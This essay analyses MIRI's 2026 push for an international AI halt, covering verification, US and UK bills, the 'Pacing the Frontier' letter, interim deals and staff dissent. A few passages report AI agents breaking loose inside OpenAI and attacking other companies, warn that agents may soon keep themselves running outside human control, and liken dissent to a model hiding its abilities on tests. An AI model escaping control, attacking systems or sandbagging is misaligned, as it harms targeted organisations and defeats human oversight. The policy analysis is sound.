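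The economic stakes are also much larger than in the usual precedents. When countries agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the market for them was worth around $10 billion. Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion at the time of the talk, though a company's valuation is not really comparable to the size of a market. Scher's rough guess was that the AI industry was about thirty times larger than the market for those chemicals. Scher saw one advantage over nuclear arms control. A bomb gives its owner power over rivals, but a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owner too, so a government that understood this would have less reason to cheat.

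Scher also volunteered the plan's technical weaknesses, saying that verifying a ban on AI research looked "pretty hard", that it was unclear whether inspectors could find smaller data centres, and that research on monitoring chips was at an early stage. These admissions are more informative than most of what MIRI's staff say in public, because they make Scher's own proposal look worse. They concern whether a halt would work and whether governments would accept one, and Scher did not conclude from them that a milder measure would be enough.

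The details were also still open to argument. In August, the proposal would have required countries to declare any cluster larger than about 8 H100-equivalents, and by November the limit was 16. At the speed the drafters assumed, 8 such chips would take about four years to reach the amount of training compute at which new models are banned, and 16 would take two. The change therefore halved the safety margin, but the rule would affect fewer people.

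MIRI's leaders also do not entirely agree on why they are pessimistic. A commenter writing as part of MIRI on its January 2024 strategy update pointed out that Soares, unlike Yudkowsky, had not flatly said that alignment is extremely difficult. The commenter also wrote that real progress on alignment would be a reason to be less confident in a shutdown.

Joe Rogero, who wrote the team's survey of cheating by AI models, is more encouraging about the politics than Scher was in 2025. In a memo updated in October 2026, he collected statements by the Chinese government and prominent Chinese figures and concluded that China had consistently signalled a willingness to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017. This only partly answers one of the most common objections to a treaty, because a government can be willing to talk about governance in general and still refuse to let American inspectors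 into its data centres.

Barnett and Scher had already put the off switch before the halt in their 2025 agenda because governments were not ready for a halt. Scher's July 2026 podcast interview, which MIRI lists as "International Coordination and the AI Off-Switch", also emphasized the off switch. MIRI's leaders share this preference about which step should come first.

Other public remarks by employees have little to do with policy. During MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, someone answering questions for MIRI told potential donors that its past work was a limited guide to its future projects, because it intended to try things unlike anything it had done. In *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, a former English teacher admitted to still struggling to find a voice after six months there, and said colleagues had encouraged them to explain why. Staff can evidently complain a little in public,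 but this complaint was about the difficulty of writing for MIRI, not about its goals.

### Pacing becomes the mainstream demand

In late July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counted 1,224 signatories the day after the letter appeared and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. He called it the most important open letter in years.

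The signatories wanted the option to slow down but did not ask anyone to do so yet. MIRI took the same approach in 2024, when it proposed an off switch to governments that were not ready to stop. Mowshowitz thought this distinction was a main reason for the letter's success, along with the choice of "pace" over "pause" and the decision not to spell out the worst dangers. MIRI does spell out those dangers, because it thinks governments will act strongly enough only if they fully understand them.

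People who supported the option had very different views of what to do with it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes some of the signatories' comments. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become sprawling. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might well do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. Writing for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, Fist and Khan argued for cheap preparations in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* and hoped that with the right ones AI might advance faster than it does today.

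Lawmakers made stronger demands in September. On September 3, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, citing the July break-in at Hugging Face. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, and would direct the government to seek international agreements, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's office. Axios wrote in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that it was unclear how much support the bill would get. On September 8, the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in the United Kingdom and require the government to champion a worldwide ban.

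Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). His post had 153 million views within 36 hours, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, said the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Two researchers still at Anthropic backed him within hours. Evan Hubinger put the risk above 10% within the next decade and wrote that there was no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried.

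Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* a few days later, calling for a global slowdown. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes the legislation he then outlined on November 30. Companies would have to assess the risks before training advanced models or using them internally, evaluators would work inside the companies, and the government could block models it considered unsafe. Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to develop its successor. Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

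Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Bourgon, Barnett and Scher have all said that governments were not willing to agree to a halt, so they would largely accept "infeasible" as a description of the politics, though not as a permanent fact. They reject "undesirable". Amodei considers a halt undesirable because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great and that people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that people could not build it safely. MIRI already believes this, so the two sides would still disagree about whether a halt is desirable even if governments became willing to agree to one.

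### The bills and the White House

Of the proposals before Congress, the Sanders–Casar bill comes closest to MIRI's demand. Landes (2026) reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the bill's pause would cover systems trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations and that violators could spend up to 20 years in prison. That threshold is ten times the one above which MIRI's draft agreement would ban new models.

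The more important difference is how the pause ends. Under the bill, advanced development could resume once a federal safety and review process was operating. A capable government might set that up in a year or two, even if no one had solved alignment. The permanent ban on superintelligence would remain, but officials would have to judge, during development, which systems were getting too close to it. The team's 2024 papers on evaluations give good reasons to doubt that they could. MIRI's draft avoids relying on that judgement by presuming that anyone who breaks the training limits is trying to build superintelligence.

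President Trump opposes pacing and binding rules. He signed executive orders to limit state regulation and preferred a voluntary partnership in which developers let American intelligence agencies examine frontier models before release, as TVW reports. After a White House lunch in the autumn, the heads of the major technology companies signed what Mowshowitz, in *AI #188*, calls a "morally binding" accord on AI safety. The accord usefully allowed the companies to meet and agree on safety standards, but a company that ignored it would break no law. Vice President Vance has used stronger language, telling companies to stop if they were building Frankenstein.

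Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November, with 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Most Senate bills need 60 votes, and Wiblin thinks supporters of an AI bill could probably find the other 4. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so even if every Democrat voted yes, supporters would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin expects that to be very hard at the current level of concern, unless Congress weakens the rules until they are not especially useful.

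Some narrower measures might clear that bar. Wiblin suggests requiring companies to secure their model weights before they train more powerful models, tightening export controls and cracking down on chip smuggling. Supermajorities might also back whistleblower protection, incident reports to Congress and some form of kill switch. The team's papers include nearly all of these as parts of an off switch. So Barnett and Scher's 2025 recommendation to build the infrastructure first also looks like a sensible judgment of what Congress would support in late 2026. But calls for an outright ban have grown faster than the team's publications would have suggested. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari asked that month for an urgent pause and a ban on superintelligence. She was responding to Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence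 Strategy* and had warned that superintelligence was arriving and that people might lose control of it.

### The post that MIRI's leaders endorsed

MIRI usually either lets an individual speak with a disclaimer or publishes a statement as an organisation. That autumn it combined the two in a blog post, listed just above one from September 16, with the byline "By Aaron Scher; endorsed by Bourgon, Soares, and Yudkowsky on behalf of MIRI". MIRI begins the post by recalling that it has warned about extinction from superintelligent AI for over two decades, and that the danger has only recently become known in the policy world.

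The byline is slight evidence about how the team and MIRI's leaders get along. Scher had helped write the team's main plans for a halt and had publicly conceded that parts of them were weak. Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky, who are MIRI's chief executive, president and founder, then put the organisation's name to a post that Scher wrote. They are unlikely to have done so if they thought Scher had given up on MIRI's main aim. But they could agree with the whole post and still give different odds of success, and the byline doesn't include Barnett, Abecassis or anyone else on the team.

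Around the same time, the leaders were also writing in their own voices. On September 16, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) marked the anniversary of the book with a review of the year, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. They discussed at length the AI agents that had broken loose inside OpenAI from May onwards and begun attacking other companies in July. In November, MIRI launched an advertising campaign with plans for cinemas and outdoor sites in New York. In *rcc's Shortform*, the LessWrong user rcc (2026) quotes Bourgon as saying that the public never agreed to the risks of superintelligence and should be able to say no. rcc thought the advertisement would not persuade newcomers because it neither defines superintelligence nor explains why it would be dangerous.

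MIRI thus responded to the new interest in pacing by pressing its own demand harder. It had done the same in June, when Anthropic supported being able to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. MIRI welcomed the attention this got and used the moment to ask its supporters to call on politicians to back an international halt.

### Could a deal come before the verification?

In much of its 2026 work, the team assumes that governments will want good verification before they sign anything important. A rival proposal in the autumn's debate was for governments to sign a rough interim deal first and improve the verification afterwards.

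The argument starts from how a president would probably come to take superintelligence seriously. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and two more to come into force. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasted thirteen days, and President Kennedy handled it with a group of about fifteen people who had poor information and disagreed with one another. If an AI emergency is more like the missile crisis, governments will use what they already have, such as spies, satellites, inspectors and export records. They would not trust an elaborate new device on the first day, even if one existed.

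According to the same proposal, fewer than 100 people were working seriously on verifying frontier AI in 2026. An interim deal might increase that number a hundredfold or more and bring in people who had spent their careers in arms control, so work on specialised chips and cryptographic proofs of how a model was trained could wait until then. The proposal recommended that researchers first work on methods that would be usable within weeks, such as inspection procedures and chip accounting, and on neglected questions such as what each side would do if talks failed.

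Some of those who discussed the proposal wanted to simplify it further. An inspector could check by eye that no fast network cables connected the racks in a data centre. Without those cables, the racks could not be used for a large training run, and the check would not reveal anybody's secrets. It would not stop researchers from looking for better methods on the same chips. But it could gain time, and governments could accept more intrusive checks later, when they were more frightened or had better equipment.

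This criticism is fair for part of the team's programme but applies much less to the rest. Scher and Thiergart's preferred long-term device, the sealed processor next to each chip, would take years, so it would not help in a thirteen-day crisis. But Scher and Thiergart's 2024 catalogue already favoured inspectors over new hardware for an agreement needed soon, and the cable check is a cruder version of their limit on bandwidth. Cankaya designed the network taps so that governments could install them in weeks or months. Somebody has to build a working prototype of such a design before the emergency, because governments in a hurry will not wait for one.

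More staff and money would not speed everything up equally, either. Ansari cited an estimate that meters built into chips need at least five and a half years to develop and spread widely enough. If nobody started before the interim deal, the deal would have to rely on inspections and spying for that long. The proposal includes a guess that China would need 10 to 14 months to reach the point where American companies had stopped. The interim deal would have to last several times longer than that, so each government would be relying on the other's good behaviour long before the meters were ready.

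MIRI has another reason for caution, because supporters of a quick deal do not all share its goals. One supporter was glad that nobody had paused AI between 2022 and 2025, since people had benefited from it and learned from working with advanced models. He or she thought the time for a pause was only now approaching. Others replied that stopping now is simpler and safer than agreeing to stop later at exactly the right moment. Barnett's 2026 paper supports stopping now. Every year of waiting adds untracked chips and better methods, and MIRI warned in another autumn memo that AI agents would probably soon be able to keep themselves running outside human control. A rough deal signed before then might be worth more than a better one signed later.

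### Does pacing reduce the risk of extinction?

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI and co-wrote *A Narrow Path*, made the opposite complaint about the autumn's proposals. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti argued that slowing down would do "nothing to mitigate the extinction threat" and that only a worldwide ban would prevent extinction.

As a criticism of pacing for its own sake, this is right. If superintelligence would kill everyone whenever anybody built it, reaching it in 2032 instead of 2030 gains two years and nothing more. But the advocates of pacing expect people to use the time. Suppose that solving alignment takes $L$ years on average, with the same chance of success in each year. The probability that someone has solved it within $T$ years is then

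$$P(T) = 1 - e^{-T/L}$$

Suppose also that superintelligence would arrive in two years at the present speed, and in four years with pacing. If $L$ is 5, pacing raises the chance of solving alignment in time from 33% to 55%, which is a very large benefit. If $L$ is 40, pacing raises it only from 5% to 10%, leaving a 90% chance of reaching superintelligence without knowing how to control it. A six-week delay hardly matters in either case, adding only about 1.5 percentage points even if $L$ is 5.

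So Miotti overstates the point, but anyone who thinks alignment will take decades to solve has good reason to agree with the conclusion. Barnett and Scher came close to it in 2025, when they rejected slow joint progress because nobody could reliably recognise a misaligned system. The calculation also omits one advantage of pacing, that a slower pace gives governments more chances to notice danger and stop altogether. It omits a disadvantage too, because companies that are allowed to go on building will keep hiring lobbyists and making more people dependent on their products, two of the developments that Barnett listed as threats to a halt.

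Miotti and MIRI also want slightly different things. ControlAI has offered members of Congress a draft bill that prohibits superintelligence while protecting other AI development for defence and the economy. MIRI's draft agreement would stop nearly all progress in general-purpose AI, because its drafters do not think anyone can say which step leads to superintelligence. MIRI's version is harder to win support for but easier to enforce, since inspectors can count chips and operations but cannot tell what a half-trained model will become by examining it.

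People also disagreed about what to do if no global agreement comes. The blogger Scott Alexander supports working for a global pause but opposed a strategy he called SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Its supporters urge careful companies to stop and worried employees to resign, whatever competitors do. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander objects that this helps the campaign for a pause but weakens the fallback, because if the pause never happens, the companies still racing will be the ones with the fewest safety-minded people. Mowshowitz replied that people who quit while raising the alarm obviously do have an effect, and Coxon's case supports him.

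MIRI faces the same trade-off if any of its work is a hedge, because campaigning against the companies may reduce its influence over how they behave if there is no halt. This mostly doesn't affect the team's research, since a chip registry or a tested method of inspection is useful whichever strategy prevails.

### How far to trust what people say in public

MIRI's public unity is weaker evidence of what its staff think because MIRI selects for it. The team's recent job advertisements ask for people willing to work toward MIRI's goals, so its hires will tend to say they share them. Barnett is a partial exception. He joined to work on alignment in December 2022, three months before Yudkowsky called for a shutdown, so MIRI can't have hired him for agreeing with that demand. When MIRI changed course in 2024, a reader of its strategy update wondered whether employees recruited for their technical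 knowledge and optimism about alignment could adapt to policy work. Barnett did, and has co-written some of the team's strongest arguments for stopping AI development. Others might have left, and their opinions would then be missing from the record.

Employees may also keep doubts to themselves out of loyalty or for the sake of their careers. This happened at the AI companies in 2026. In *AI #185*, Mowshowitz described the weeks around Coxon's resignation as a "preference cascade", in which people finally admitted that they thought AI might kill everyone once they saw others admit it. Anyone who had judged those employees by their silence in the spring would have badly underestimated their fears. At MIRI the pressure would be to hide optimism, since a researcher there can freely say that AI may kill everyone but would find it awkward to say that Amodei's proposals might be enough.

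The arithmetic for a model that hides its abilities on a test applies to people too. Imagine an observer who thinks there is a 20% chance that a given researcher privately considers a milder policy sufficient. If such a researcher had only a 10% chance of saying so in public, silence would be likely either way, and the observer's estimate should fall to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8} \approx 18\%$$

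The figures are invented, but the result does not depend much on them as long as dissenters rarely speak publicly. A shortage of public dissent is therefore weak evidence that everyone agrees, but it is not evidence of secret disagreement, which would need separate support.

Signatures are similarly hard to interpret. Danny Sawyer signed a letter in favour of tools for pacing while doubting that anyone should use them. Outsiders know this only because the organisers published the signatories' comments. Nobody has published comparable comments from the four people who wrote the draft agreement. One of them may see it mainly as a way to show that a treaty is possible, while another may expect governments to adopt something like it.

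When an interviewer asked Bourgon what motivates the heads of AI companies, he said he tries hard not to pretend he knows. He looked instead at what they had written before they were rich and at what their lobbyists do now, which in his view is to resist regulation. This is a sensible way to judge the team too. The most useful evidence about it is what its members say against their own interest, such as Scher's account of the treaty's weak points, and what they work on when they choose the question themselves.

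Thiergart no longer leads the team, but people leave jobs for many reasons, so the change alone is not evidence about policy. The January 2024 footnote is better evidence, because MIRI printed Thiergart's explanation of a disagreement in its own strategy document. MIRI was therefore not suppressing all dissent, which makes the later silence slightly more meaningful. But Thiergart was disputing how MIRI should divide its effort, and MIRI would find it much harder to print a footnote in which one of its researchers argued that the world doesn't need a halt.
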